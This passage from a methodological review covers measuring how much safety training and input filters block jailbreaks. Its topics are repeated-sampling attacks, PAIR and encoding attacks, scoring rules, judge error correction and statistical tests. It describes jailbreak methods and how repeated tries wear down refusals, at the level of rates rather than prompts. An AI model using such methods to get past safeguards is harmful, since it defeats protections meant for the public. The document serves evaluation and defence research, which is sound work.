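Nguyen and colleagues ran a similar test under more ordinary conditions. They sent 50 AdvBench requests to a Llama 2 model 100 times each, at a temperature of 0.8, the default in a common program for running models. None of the requests had succeeded with one try. With 100 tries, half succeeded according to a judge that looked for specific and convincing help, and all succeeded according to one that only checked for refusal phrases. The stricter judge had 100 chances to make a mistake on each request, so the 50% may be too high.

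The average success rate on one try isn't enough to predict the rate over many. Suppose the average is 20%. If one fifth of requests always succeed and the rest never do, the rate will still be 20% after 50 tries. But if every request succeeds a fifth of the time, nearly all will have succeeded at least once by then. Experimenters should therefore record results for each request as well as the overall average.

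Repeated tries also change how a model compares with a pattern filter. The filter gives the same answer every time it receives the same prompt, but a model that usually refuses may eventually comply. Suppose an untrained model answers an attack prompt 95% of the time and a trained one 2% of the time. On one try, training adds 93 points. Over 50 independent tries, the untrained model is almost certain to answer at least once and the trained model has a 64% chance of doing so, which leaves training with 36 points. A filter that matches the prompt would still block all 50. (An attacker who rewords the prompt between tries may get past the filter too.)

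Llama 2 dates from 2023, and current models are much harder to break. In November 2026, a jailbreak attack seeking help with chemical weapons had a 1.4% chance of succeeding in one attempt against GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance against Gemini 4 Neon, according to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. If every attack had a 1.4% chance and attempts were independent, repeating one attack 50 times would succeed at least once about half the time. The real figure would be lower if a few attacks accounted for most of the successes, because repeating the others would help little.

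*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) compares four leading models by how much an attacker would have to spend to find a reliable jailbreak, so it doesn't need to set a fixed number of tries.

### Reporting a range of attack settings

Most attacks have settings, such as the number of times an attacking model may rewrite a prompt. Researchers often report results for only one combination of settings, usually a successful one. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) argue for reporting results across the whole range of settings. They tested two attacks on 100 HarmBench requests. The first, PAIR, uses one language model to revise prompts for another, and they ran it with three templates and up to three rounds of revision. The second teaches the target model a code and then sends the request in that code.

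| Attack and target model | Settings tested | Average success | Best setting | Requests that succeeded with any setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral-7B | 9 | 40% | 69% | 88% |
| PAIR, Qwen3-0.6B | 9 | 52% | 75% | 93% |
| Code, Mistral-7B | 36 | 16% | 81% | 100% |
| Code, Llama-3.1-8B | 36 | 3% | 17% | 43% |

They propose publishing all three percentages, along with a measure of how unusual the best setting is:

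variant sensitivity = (best success rate − average success rate) / best success rate

This is 0.43 for PAIR and 0.80 for the code attack, both on Mistral-7B. The best result for the code attack is therefore about five times the average.

The average depends on which settings the researchers include. On Mistral-7B, 15 of the 36 settings for the code attack never succeeded, and adding more useless settings would lower the average. The last column is also hard to interpret, because using more settings gives the attack more tries at each request. PAIR's best template succeeded on 69% of requests, and running it three times could raise that to as much as 97% if every request were equally vulnerable. The 88% therefore doesn't prove that different templates work on different requests. A fairer comparison would give the best setting as many tries as all the settings together.

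The case for reporting a range of settings is still strong, particularly when measuring the effect of training. Almost every attack will fail at a very weak setting, with or without training, and almost every attack may succeed against both models at a very strong one. If an experimenter tested only one of these extremes, training would seem to add little, even if it made a large difference at the settings in between. Reporting all four block rates at several settings would reveal that difference.

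A wide range of settings still leaves out attackers who adapt to a defence, and they succeed far more often than fixed prompts do. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), adaptive attacks succeeded over 95% of the time against two defences, where fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time. If a two-by-two experiment includes adaptive attackers, they should have the same search budget against each of the four combinations.

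## Deciding whether a reply counts as a block

An experimenter has to decide which replies count as blocks, and different scoring rules can give opposite results. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates harmful requests into languages that are rare in training data. The attack succeeded on 96% of requests when every reply without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, but on 2.7% when a language model graded how useful the replies were. For one of the three models, the researchers read the 50 final replies and found that 31 just translated the request back into English.

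### Six kinds of reply

An attack prompt can fail to get harmful help in several different ways:

| Reply | Harmful help? | What deserves the credit |
|---|---|---|
| Stock message from a filter | No | The filter |
| Explicit refusal by the model | No | Training, if the untrained model would have helped |
| Safe partial answer | No | Training, if the untrained model would have helped |
| Useless or wrong answer | No | Usually neither defence |
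| Rate limit or error | Unknown | Neither defence |
| Harmful answer | Yes | None, since the defences failed |

Because training's contribution is a difference, the experimenter counts refusals and safe partial answers from both the trained and the untrained model, then subtracts.

Useless answers usually come from a lack of ability or from an attack that has garbled the request. If they count as blocks and both models give them to the same prompts, they cancel when one model's block rate is subtracted from the other's. But if the model without safety training is less capable, as base models often are, it gives more useless answers, and the difference understates the training's effect.

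Rate limits and server errors give no information about safety training or input filters. The experimenter should resend those prompts and exclude any that keep failing. Suppose a trained model blocks 60% of the prompts that reach it, but 10% of requests fail because of a rate limit. Counting the failures as blocks would raise the block rate to 64%, and the extra 4 points would look like an effect of training.

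Experimenters need written rules for borderline replies. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) counts a reply as a refusal if it offers vague clarifications and no substance, or if the model adopts a jailbreak persona but writes only mild content. Replies that remain ambiguous stay in the total but count neither as harmful compliance nor as false refusals. A model that gave many ambiguous replies would therefore look better on both measures, so experimenters should report how many there were.

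### Safe partial answers

Many newer models are hard to score because their developers have trained them not to refuse outright. For GPT-5, Yuan and colleagues describe training with three kinds of reply: a direct answer, a "safe completion" that stays general, and a refusal that offers alternatives. Under OpenAI's revised policy, for example, a model may give a broad overview of common car theft methods, but not practical guidance. Such an overview may contain no apology or "I can't", so a rule based on refusal phrases would count it as a successful attack.

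OpenAI compared two models that differed only in the type of safety training. Human reviewers, who didn't know which model was which, rated 90% of the replies from the safe-completion model as safe, against 87% for the model trained to refuse. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. A rule that looks for refusal phrases would probably have scored the safe-completion model as less protected, even though the reviewers rated it at least as safe.

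Whether a partial answer counts as a block also depends on whether the prompt is harmful. *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026) sorts replies to harmless prompts into direct refusals, safe partial compliance and full compliance, and counts both kinds of compliance as successes. On a harmful prompt, safe partial compliance would be a block, because the test is then whether an attacker got help rather than whether an ordinary user did.

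A yes-or-no score also doesn't measure how harmful the failures are, so safety training could make the remaining failures much less dangerous without changing the block rate. On prompts about dangerous biology, OpenAI's grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe replies as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% for the older o3. The two models differ in much more than their safety training, so this gap can't be attributed to safety training alone.

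### Searching for refusal phrases

The simplest scoring method searches each reply for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot help with that". It always gives the same result for the same text, and anyone can inspect the list of phrases. In 2026, some of the experimenters who found no benefit from safety training scored replies this way.

The accuracy of phrase matching varies a great deal. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) tested a phrase rule against hand labels of a model's replies to 50 harmful instructions. The rule never mistook another kind of reply for a refusal, but it recognised only 36% of the refusals. Phrase matching did much better in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), where it agreed with human reviewers on 90% of replies. A trained classifier agreed on 96%, and the reviewers disagreed with each other about some of the partial answers.

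A rule can also count too many replies as refusals. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) used patterns that covered ethical disclaimers and warnings about misuse as well as plain refusals. The resulting labels matched those of human reviewers on 80% of replies but included more refusals, likely because a model can warn about misuse and then answer anyway.

One reason for the variation is that models word their refusals differently. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) sorted refusals by the reason given. GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals, while Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason in 92%. GPT-4o and the other older models also often repeated much the same wording. A phrase list written for the older models may therefore miss many refusals by newer ones.

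Even a rule that detected every refusal would count safe partial answers and useless answers as successful attacks, because it doesn't check whether the reply helped the attacker.

### Scoring by usefulness

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, proposed scoring replies by how useful they would be to an attacker. They had tried to reproduce a published attack on GPT-4 with a reported success rate of 43%, and found that the replies were mostly vacuous or incoherent. In their method, a language model reads the request and the reply, decides whether the reply is a refusal, and rates how specific and how convincing it is. Each rating runs from 1 to 5, rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

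score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Here "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, so every refusal scores 0. An incoherent reply also scores 0 or close to it.

To test the method, the researchers had five people rate each of 1,361 replies on the same scale. Phrase matching overestimated attack success by 0.48 on average, almost half the scale, while the new method overestimated it by 0.01. Phrase matching also tended to rank weaker jailbreaks above stronger ones (its correlation with the human ranking was −0.39, compared with 0.85 for the new method). HarmBench's classifier, developed at about the same time, did nearly as well as the new method.

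A usefulness score can still misjudge a safe partial answer. Suppose the judge rates a well-written general overview 2 for specificity and 5 for how convincing it is. The score is (0.25 + 1) / 2, or about 0.63. Nguyen and colleagues count anything above 0.5 as a success, so the overview would count as harmful help even if the developer's policy allowed it. The grading instructions also tell the judge to give the higher rating when in doubt, which makes this error more likely. Experimenters testing models that give safe partial answers should include the policy in the judge's instructions, as OpenAI did.

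In their experiment with 100 tries at each plain request, Nguyen and colleagues compared four ways of scoring the replies:

| Scoring method | Requests with at least one success |
|---|---|
| No refusal phrase in the reply | 100% |
| Trained classifier | 80% |
| Language model using the StrongREJECT criteria | 50% |
| Informal reading by one of the researchers | about 42% |

Some of the replies without refusal phrases were incoherent text that contained words from the request. The graded judge comes closest to the human reading, but only one person did that reading. The judge was also a different model from the one Souly and colleagues checked, so their accuracy figures don't apply to it.

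Against an attack that wraps requests in nested science-fiction stories, the classifier recorded no successes, while the graded judge recorded a 37% success rate. The classifier was therefore not always more lenient than the graded judge, so an experimenter can't correct for a doubtful judge by assuming that its results are always too high.

### Jailbreaks that spoil the answer

A model can comply with a harmful request and still give a bad answer. It is hard to measure how often, because few people can safely check instructions for a weapon. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, got around this by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers, mostly in mathematics and biology. They then used jailbreaks to get past the refusals and checked the answers. Their measure is

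jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) / original accuracy

They calculate the accuracy after the jailbreak only from prompts that the model answered, so that refusals don't count as wrong answers.

The jailbreak tax, the share of its original accuracy that a model loses when jailbroken, reached 92% on mathematics. A Llama 3.1 model with 70 billion parameters solved 94% of a set of school math problems before it was jailbroken. When another language model rewrote the prompts to get past its refusals, it solved only about 8%, a tax of 91%. Other jailbreaks, including one that fills the prompt with examples of compliance, reduced accuracy only slightly. How often a jailbreak got an answer did not clearly predict how much accuracy the model lost.

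These losses may not carry over directly to harmful requests, because instructions with several errors might still help an attacker, whereas a single error makes a mathematical answer wrong.

Souly and colleagues found that the jailbreaks that best overcame refusals also tended to worsen the answers of Dolphin, a model whose makers had tried to remove its safety training. The loss of quality therefore largely cancels out when an experimenter compares models with and without safety training on the same jailbreak. But a real attacker wouldn't need a jailbreak against the model without safety training, so this comparison misses most of the quality that attackers lose by having to use one.

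Suppose a model without safety training gives useful help with 95% of plain requests. A jailbreak gets past a trained model 90% of the time but makes half the answers useless, so the attacker gets useful help 45% of the time. If the jailbreak damages the untrained model's answers equally, that model gives useful help 47.5% of the time. If we sent the jailbreak to both models, training would appear to block only 2.5% of attacks. But an attacker would send plain requests to the untrained model and get useful help 95% of the time, so training prevents harmful help in 50% of cases. Testing plain requests as well as jailbreaks reveals this difference.

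### How far to trust judges and people

Automated judges vary almost as much as phrase rules. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared several judges with human labels on 596 replies. A classifier trained for the task found 97% of the harmful replies, and 84% of the replies it flagged were harmful. For three general language models used as judges, 81% to 94% of the flagged replies were harmful, but the models found only 6% to 65% of the harmful replies. A judge at the low end of that range would make nearly any model look safe.

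A judge that does well on one set of replies may do worse on another. Safety experiments often change the attacks, the models and the data, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that judges become less reliable when any of these change.

Alotaibi and Ahmed, who tested stacks of safeguards, measured the consistency of their grader, a language model using the StrongREJECT rubric with its randomness setting at zero. They sent it the same reply twice in 6,474 cases, and its verdict on whether the attack had succeeded changed in 4.7% of them. They therefore had it judge each reply five times and took the majority verdict.

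The grader also declined to judge 240 of 8,003 replies, apparently because it was itself a safety-trained model. A second grader found that 167 of the 240 were successful attacks. Recording the missing verdicts as "no harmful help" would have made the attacks look less successful than they were.

One of the researchers then read 618 replies without knowing the grader's verdicts or which safeguard had been in place. By the researcher's judgement, the grader was right about 85% of the attacks it called successful but identified only 69% of the successful attacks. The grader was probably more accurate overall, because the sample deliberately included many of the replies that were hardest to judge. When the grader's five verdicts on a reply were split, the majority agreed with the researcher only 56% of the time.

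People also disagree about how to label replies. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports 95% agreement among three experts, and 88% for GPT-4, on 100 pairs of prompts and replies based on AdvBench, whose requests are mostly blatantly harmful. When Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues labelled replies to 1,000 more varied requests, they agreed with one another only 75% of the time, and with Llama Guard, the classifier they used as a judge, 78% of the time. Some of those requests weren't clearly harmful, such as one asking why guns should be banned entirely.

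Human review is still the best available reference, but only if the reviewers have a written standard and don't know which condition each reply came from. At least two reviewers should label each reply, so that readers can see how often the reviewers disagreed.

### How scoring errors shrink the result

The effect of an imperfect scoring rule is easy to calculate. Let b be the true block rate, s the share of true blocks that the rule detects, and f the share of non-blocks that it wrongly reports as blocks. Then

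measured block rate = s × b + f × (1 − b) = f + (s − f) × b

Now compare a trained model with an untrained one, using a rule that has the same s and f for both. The first f cancels in the subtraction, which leaves

measured contribution = (s − f) × true contribution

If the rule detects a tenth of true blocks and never reports a false one, s is 0.1 and f is 0, so a true contribution of 60 points appears as 6. With the phrase rule from *Beyond a Single Direction* (s = 0.36, f = 0), the same contribution would appear as about 22 points if refusals were the only kind of block. With the guard model tested on the same replies (s = 0.84, f = 0.12), it would appear as 43.

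Random inconsistency in a judge has the same effect on a smaller scale. If every verdict by Alotaibi and Ahmed's grader had the same chance of flipping, a disagreement rate of 4.7% would imply that about 2.4% of single verdicts had flipped, which would shrink a 60-point difference to about 57 points.

The error can also distort the comparison between training and the filter. Operators usually count the filter's blocks from its logs, which miss nothing, and use the phrase rule only for the model's replies. In the worked example with 1,000 prompts, a phrase rule that found a tenth of the model's blocks would give these results:

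| | True contribution | Measured contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Training, with no filter | 55 points | 5.5 points |
| Filter, with no safety training | 19 points | 19.9 points |

The filter would appear almost four times as effective as the training, although the training really blocks almost three times as much.

### Unequal errors create false differences

The scoring rule often makes different errors on different models, and the result can then be wrong in either direction. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two equally safe systems, each of which gives harmful help in half of all attacks. The judge is right about 80% of the replies from each system, but the measured attack success rates are 46% and 60%. Those figures imply the following error rates:

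| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True block rate | 50% | 50% |
| True blocks that the judge recognises (s) | 84% | 70% |
| Non-blocks reported as blocks (f) | 24% | 10% |
| Measured block rate | 54% | 40% |

If System A were a safety-trained model and System B its counterpart without safety training, the experimenter would report that safety training contributed 14 points when it had contributed nothing. Checking that the judge was equally accurate on both systems wouldn't have revealed the error.

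Chouldechova and colleagues also describe real cases. Two judges often mistook a distinctive safe reply by Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with other models. In another comparison, a rule-based judge scored the same attack at 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a language-model judge scored it at 64% and 36%, reversing the order of the two models.

Safe partial answers make such reversals likely. Suppose an older model blocks 50% of attacks, all with blunt refusals, and a phrase rule detects 90% of those blocks. A newer model blocks 80% of attacks, often by giving a safe partial answer, and the rule detects only 36% of those blocks. The measured block rates would be 45% and 29%, so the newer model would appear 16 percentage points worse, although its true block rate is 30 points higher.

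Verdicts can also be missing more often for one model than for another. Alotaibi and Ahmed's grader gave no verdict on 28 of 300 replies from the undefended model, but it judged every reply from the model behind a guard, because the guard had blocked nearly everything. Counting the missing verdicts as blocks would have reduced the guard's measured effect from 71 points to 63.

### Correcting the rate with a hand-labelled sample

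An experimenter can estimate s and f by having people label a random sample of the replies. Rearranging the earlier formula gives the corrected rate:

true block rate = (measured block rate − f) / (s − f)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this kind of correction and a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in both the judge's error rates and the main results.

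Suppose reviewers label 200 of the trained model's replies and find 120 blocks and 80 non-blocks. The scoring rule caught 60 of the 120 blocks, so s is 0.5, and wrongly counted 4 of the 80 non-blocks as blocks, so f is 0.05. If the measured block rate over all the replies is 32%, the corrected rate is (0.32 − 0.05) / (0.5 − 0.05), or 60%. If the untrained model has a measured rate of 7.25% and labelling gives the same s and f, its corrected rate is 5%. The correction raises the estimated contribution of training from about 25 percentage points to 55.

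The experimenter should label a sample from each of the four conditions, because the error rates may differ between them. An untrained model may block so rarely that a random sample contains only a few blocks, which makes the estimate of s for that model very uncertain. When true blocks are rare, however, the corrected rate depends little on s and heavily on f.

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* suggests correcting attack success rates for the judge's precision, the share of its reported successes that are real. This correction alone doesn't account for successes the judge missed. Precision also changes with the true success rate. A judge that finds 90% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 10% of the others has a precision of 99% when the true success rate is 95%, but 86% when it is 40%. Precision measured on a model without safety training therefore shouldn't be used to correct the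 results for a safety-trained one.

The correction can't make a very poor rule usable. If reviewers find that a phrase rule caught 10 of 100 true blocks, the 95% confidence interval for s runs from about 5.5% to 17%. A measured contribution of 6 points could then correspond to a true contribution of anywhere from about 35 points to more than 100, and values above 100 are impossible. When s is close to f, the experimenter should instead score the saved replies again with a better judge.

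## Hypotheses, tests and sample size

Even with a perfect judge, measured block rates vary somewhat between samples of prompts from the same population. The model's replies also vary from run to run. A statistical test estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one measured.

### The hypotheses

A test compares an alternative hypothesis with a null hypothesis, which the experimenter assumes until the data make it implausible. Below, T, N, F and B are the block rates in the whole population of attacks, and the margin m is the smallest contribution that would matter to the operator.

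| Question | Null hypothesis | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Does training change the block rate on its own? | T − N = 0 | T − N ≠ 0 |
| Does training change the block rate behind the filter? | B − F = 0 | B − F ≠ 0 |
| Is the added contribution too small to matter? | B − F ≥ m | B − F < m |

A test produces a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the measured one if the null hypothesis is true. Researchers usually reject the null hypothesis when p is 0.05 or less.

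Failing to reject B − F = 0 doesn't show that B − F is less than m, because the experiment may have been too small. Claiming that training adds nothing worthwhile requires the test in the last row of the table, where the null hypothesis is that B − F is at least m. The same test works for training's standalone contribution, with T − N in place of B − F.

The hypotheses use ≠ because training can also make a model easier to attack, as safety tuning did with some kinds of unfinished prompt. An experimenter who cares only about improvements can use a one-sided test, but has to decide this in advance because it halves the p-value.

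### Fixing the plan before the run

The prompts, the scoring rule and the margin all affect the result, so an experimenter who chooses them after seeing the data can get almost any answer. For example, someone who finds that training might add as much as 7.9 points can set the margin at 8 and call the effect unimportant.

The choice of test can determine whether a result is statistically significant. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, compared two models on 10,042 questions and found a gap of 0.46 points. An approximate version of the paired test gave p = 0.049 and the exact version gave 0.054, so a researcher could have reported the gap as significant or not at the 0.05 level by choosing between them. The number of prompts should also be fixed in advance, because adding prompts until p falls below 0.05 produces too many false positives. Some tests allow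 continuous checking, but in one of Kotawala's comparisons they roughly doubled the number of questions needed.

Some experimenters already fix parts of their study in advance. Maiorano locked the 45 original prompts before the run and checked a digital fingerprint of the file each time. Pratap and colleagues wrote down what each defence's failure should look like before they inspected the data. The fullest example is Alseelawi and Aljumaily's (2026) plan, in *Qistas*, for testing whether models treat social groups in Iraq alike. They published their hypotheses, measures, exclusion rules and tests before running any model, and promised to log any later change publicly.

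Researchers have to review a set of prompts before locking it, because locking a set doesn't make it a good one. When Alseelawi and Aljumaily reviewed their first 58 items, 24 of the 25 groups of related items failed at least one check.

### The paired test

All conditions in the two-by-two experiment receive the same prompts, so the right test compares two conditions prompt by prompt. The usual choice is the exact McNemar test, which uses only the prompts on which the two conditions differ. A prompt that both conditions block, or that neither blocks, gives no evidence about which condition blocks more.

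Let g be the number of prompts blocked only with training and l the number blocked only without it. If training makes no difference overall, each of these g + l prompts is equally likely to fall on either side, like the toss of a fair coin. The p-value is therefore

p = 2 × probability of at least max(g, l) heads in g + l tosses

If the formula gives a value above 1, p is set to 1. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) provides an example from another field. On 20 tasks, a new method succeeded on eight where the old one failed, and failed on one where the old one succeeded. The chance of at least eight heads in nine fair coin tosses is 10/512, and doubling this for a two-sided test gives a p of about 0.039. The calculation excludes the 11 tasks on which the methods agreed.

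If the baseline refuses nothing, the two models can differ only on prompts that the trained model blocks. Six such prompts give p = 2 × (1/2)⁶ = 0.031, while five give p = 0.063. As *SudoBench* (2026) points out, the test can't reject the null at 0.05 with five or fewer differing pairs, however large the true effect.

Fisher's exact test is a common alternative, but it assumes that each condition received a separate set of prompts. It can therefore miss a real contribution from safety training when a filter is also in place. Suppose a filter blocks 50 of 100 prompts, the untrained model blocks none of the rest and the trained model blocks eight. The McNemar test compares eight with zero and gives p = 0.008. Fisher's test compares 58 blocks with 50 and gives p of about 0.32, because it ignores that the filter blocked the same 50 prompts in both conditions.

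When the baseline blocks nothing, the choice between a paired and an unpaired test matters little, because no prompt is blocked in both conditions. Comparing six blocks out of 45 with none out of 45, Fisher's unpaired test gives p = 0.026 and McNemar's paired test gives p = 0.031. Maiorano used Fisher's test on shared prompts, and Pratap and colleagues used another unpaired test and acknowledged this. Across 40 comparisons of language models, Kotawala found that an unpaired calculation required a median of 2.15 times as many questions as a paired one.

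*Instability Floors* (2026) notes that the McNemar test is valid with one reply per prompt in each condition, and that it can miss effects that cancel out. If training blocks 20 new prompts but makes the model answer 20 others that it used to refuse, the net contribution is zero and p is 1. An operator would still want to know about both groups, so the results should report g and l alongside the p-value.

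### How many prompts

An experiment's power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size, and researchers commonly aim for 80%. If the baseline refuses nothing and training alone blocks 5% of the attack population, the experimenter needs about 160 prompts for an 80% chance of seeing the six blocks that the test requires. With 45 prompts, training would have to block about 17% of attacks for the same chance.

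An input filter reduces the usable sample further. If it recognises 90% of a suite of 160 attack prompts, only about 16 reach the model. The experimenter can save money by running a pattern filter first and sending the model only the prompts that pass, since results for the blocked prompts can't differ between the two conditions. The experimenter still needs to collect enough prompts that pass.

Power also depends on how often the two conditions disagree, as *Blinded sample size review for McNemar's test* (2026) explains for clinical trials. If δ is the contribution and d the share of prompts on which the conditions differ, the number needed for 80% power is roughly

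n = 7.85 × (d − δ²) / δ²

A contribution of 5 points might come from 5% of prompts changing from answered to blocked, with none changing the other way. The formula then gives a sample size of about 150 prompts, close to the exact figure of 160. If 15% of prompts change from answered to blocked and 10% change from blocked to answered, the contribution is still 5 points, but the number needed rises to about 780. Random variation in the replies also raises the number needed, because it makes results differ between conditions even where training changes nothing.

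Averaging several replies to each prompt reduces the random variation in its score. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) works through an invented comparison of two models on 198 questions. The smallest difference that the experiment has an 80% chance of detecting is 13.2 points with one answer per question and 7.5 points with ten. Further answers would help little, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the choice of questions.

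Any null result should be reported with the minimum detectable effect, the smallest difference the experiment could reliably detect. Some researchers instead calculate the experiment's power to detect the difference they observed. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) rejects that practice because the calculation adds no information beyond the p-value.

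### Intervals when nothing is blocked

A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated experiments. The textbook version for a block rate is

rate ± 1.96 × √(rate × (1 − rate) / n)

If a model blocks none of the prompts, the interval based on the central limit theorem (CLT) is 0% ± 0, which wrongly implies certainty that the model never blocks anything. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that the formula also does badly in less extreme cases. In simulated tests of 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. Miller had recommended this kind of interval a few months earlier, and it works well with thousands of questions. For small sets, Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian or Wilson intervals.

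The Wilson interval contains every true rate that the observed result would not contradict. With no blocks its lower limit is zero, and its upper limit is

upper limit = 3.84 / (n + 3.84)

where 3.84 is 1.96 squared.

| Independent prompts, none blocked | Upper limit on the block rate |
|---|---|
| 45 | 7.9% |
| 100 | 3.7% |
| 200 | 1.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.4% |

An experimenter needs at least 73 independent prompts to bring the limit below 5%. For 45 prompts, the exact Clopper–Pearson interval gives almost the same limit, although it is often wider than necessary.

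These limits apply to a block rate. They also apply to training's contribution if n is the number of prompts sent to both models and the trained model blocked none that the other let through. This holds because the contribution can't exceed the share of prompts that only the trained model blocks.

### Paraphrases and repeated runs

Experimenters often enlarge a small sample by paraphrasing each prompt or running it several times, but the extra replies aren't independent. A model that refuses a request once will probably refuse it again, so a fifth reply to it adds much less information than a reply to a new request.

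The usual measure of the similarity is the intraclass correlation, ρ, the share of the total variation that lies between prompts rather than between replies to the same prompt. If every prompt gets m replies (m here is a count, not the margin), the variance of the block rate is larger than it would be with independent replies by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

For 200 prompts run five times each with ρ = 0.69, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.69 = 3.76. The 1,000 replies therefore carry about as much information as 266 independent ones, and an interval that ignores this is about half as wide as it should be. More runs per prompt would barely help, because 200 prompts can never provide more information than 200/ρ, or about 290, independent replies.

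The value 0.69 comes from Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiments on Vicuna. In a model of all their attack attempts, the harmful request accounted for 69% of the variation in success. On Llama 2 the figure was 50%, which would make the 1,000 replies equivalent to about 334 independent ones. Each attempt used a newly searched prompt, and many faced different safeguards, so neither figure describes reruns of a single prompt. Both also measure variation in log odds instead of in the yes-or-no results. The correlation of 0.62 between their repeated attacks on undefended Vicuna is based on yes-or-no results, and would make the replies equivalent to about 287 independent ones.

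Other tasks give very different values of ρ. In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026), which ran an AI agent ten times on each of 36 facts, ρ was only 0.077. *Who Gets Named* (2026) found 0.258 in a study of which people language models mention. With 20 replies per prompt, even that value meant that 2,400 replies carried only as much information as 407 independent ones. Asking a model to judge the same item repeatedly adds even less information. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones on one benchmark. An experimenter should therefore estimate ρ from a pilot run instead of assuming 0.69.

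A comparison between two conditions should use the correlation of the differences within groups, not the correlation of the block rates. Some requests are harder to get answered than others under any condition, and subtracting one condition's results from the other's cancels that shared difficulty, so a design effect calculated from block rates can be far too large. But even a tiny correlation in the differences matters when the groups are big. Kotawala grouped about 12,000 exam questions into 14 subjects and found a correlation of just 0.036 in the differences between two models. With about 859 questions per subject, the design effect was 31.5, which raised the number of questions needed from 432 to 13,621. An attack suite that applies a handful of jailbreak templates to hundreds of requests could have the same problem.

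The simplest remedy is to treat each prompt, with all its paraphrases and reruns, as one unit of analysis. The experimenter averages the results for each prompt in each condition, takes the difference between conditions and tests these differences across prompts. A sign-flip test, which Alseelawi and Aljumaily plan to use for some of their measures, randomly reverses the signs of the prompts' differences many times and counts how often the average is at least as large as the real one. A cluster bootstrap gives a confidence interval by repeatedly resampling whole prompts with all their replies.

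Alotaibi and Ahmed used the McNemar test to compare Vicuna with and without the safeguard that runs altered copies of each prompt. Of 300 paired attempts, 43 succeeded only without the safeguard and 15 only with it, for p = 0.0003. But the 300 attempts were three runs on each of 100 requests, so they may not be independent. If the differences had been identical across all three runs, the design effect would be 3 and p would be roughly 0.03. The safeguard probably does help, but the evidence could be a good deal weaker than the published p-value suggests.

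When nothing is blocked, there is no variation, so neither the bootstrap nor an estimate of ρ is useful. Treating 1,000 replies to 200 prompts as independent would give an upper limit of 0.4%. Counting each prompt once gives 1.9%, which is a safe limit for any ρ. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, warns against putting the 266 into an exact interval as a compromise, because that interval assumes a whole number of independent trials.

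Kaur also gives an example of the problem with not separating prompts from responses. Anthropic reported that Claude 2 gave a response judged worse than a standard refusal on four of 328 harmful prompts, but it had sampled five responses to each. These figures give an interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts with a bad response, but they aren't enough to calculate the share of responses that were bad, which is what a user would experience.

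### Showing that a contribution is small

To show that training adds less than the margin, the experimenter calculates a 90% confidence interval for B − F and checks whether its upper end is below the margin. A 90% interval leaves 5% on each side, which matches a one-sided test at 0.05. If the lower end is also above minus the margin, the two conditions are equivalent for practical purposes. Statisticians call this pair of checks an equivalence test.

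Suppose an operator has decided in advance that a contribution below 5 points isn't worth having, and two experiments both measure 1 point:

| | 100 prompts | 400 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked only with training | 4 | 16 |
| Blocked only without training | 3 | 12 |
| McNemar test of no difference | p = 1.0 | p = 0.57 |
| 90% interval for the contribution | −3.3 to 5.3 points | −1.2 to 3.2 points |
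| Is a contribution of 5 points ruled out? | No | Yes |

Neither experiment finds a significant difference, but only the larger one supports the claim that training adds too little to matter. The intervals use the normal approximation, which is rough when outcomes differ on as few as seven prompts. If training added nothing and outcomes differed by chance on 7% of prompts, ruling out a 5-point improvement with 80% power would take about 170 prompts, and ruling out a 2-point improvement would take about 1,100.

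Scoring errors shrink the measured contribution but not the margin. If the scoring rule detects half of all true blocks and has no false positives, an upper limit of 3.2 measured points corresponds to 6.4 true points, and the larger experiment no longer passes. The experimenter should correct the contribution and its interval for these errors before comparing them with the margin.

Maiorano informally claims that the data exclude contributions above 5 points. That comparison used a stub that never refuses, so an upper limit on one block rate was enough. Comparing two real models usually takes far more data. Kaur calculates that if a model gives harmful replies to 1% of prompts, a test with 299 prompts has less than a 5% chance of producing none. Detecting that a second model has half that rate, with 80% power and separate prompts for each model, takes about 4,670 prompts per model.

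### Testing many attack categories

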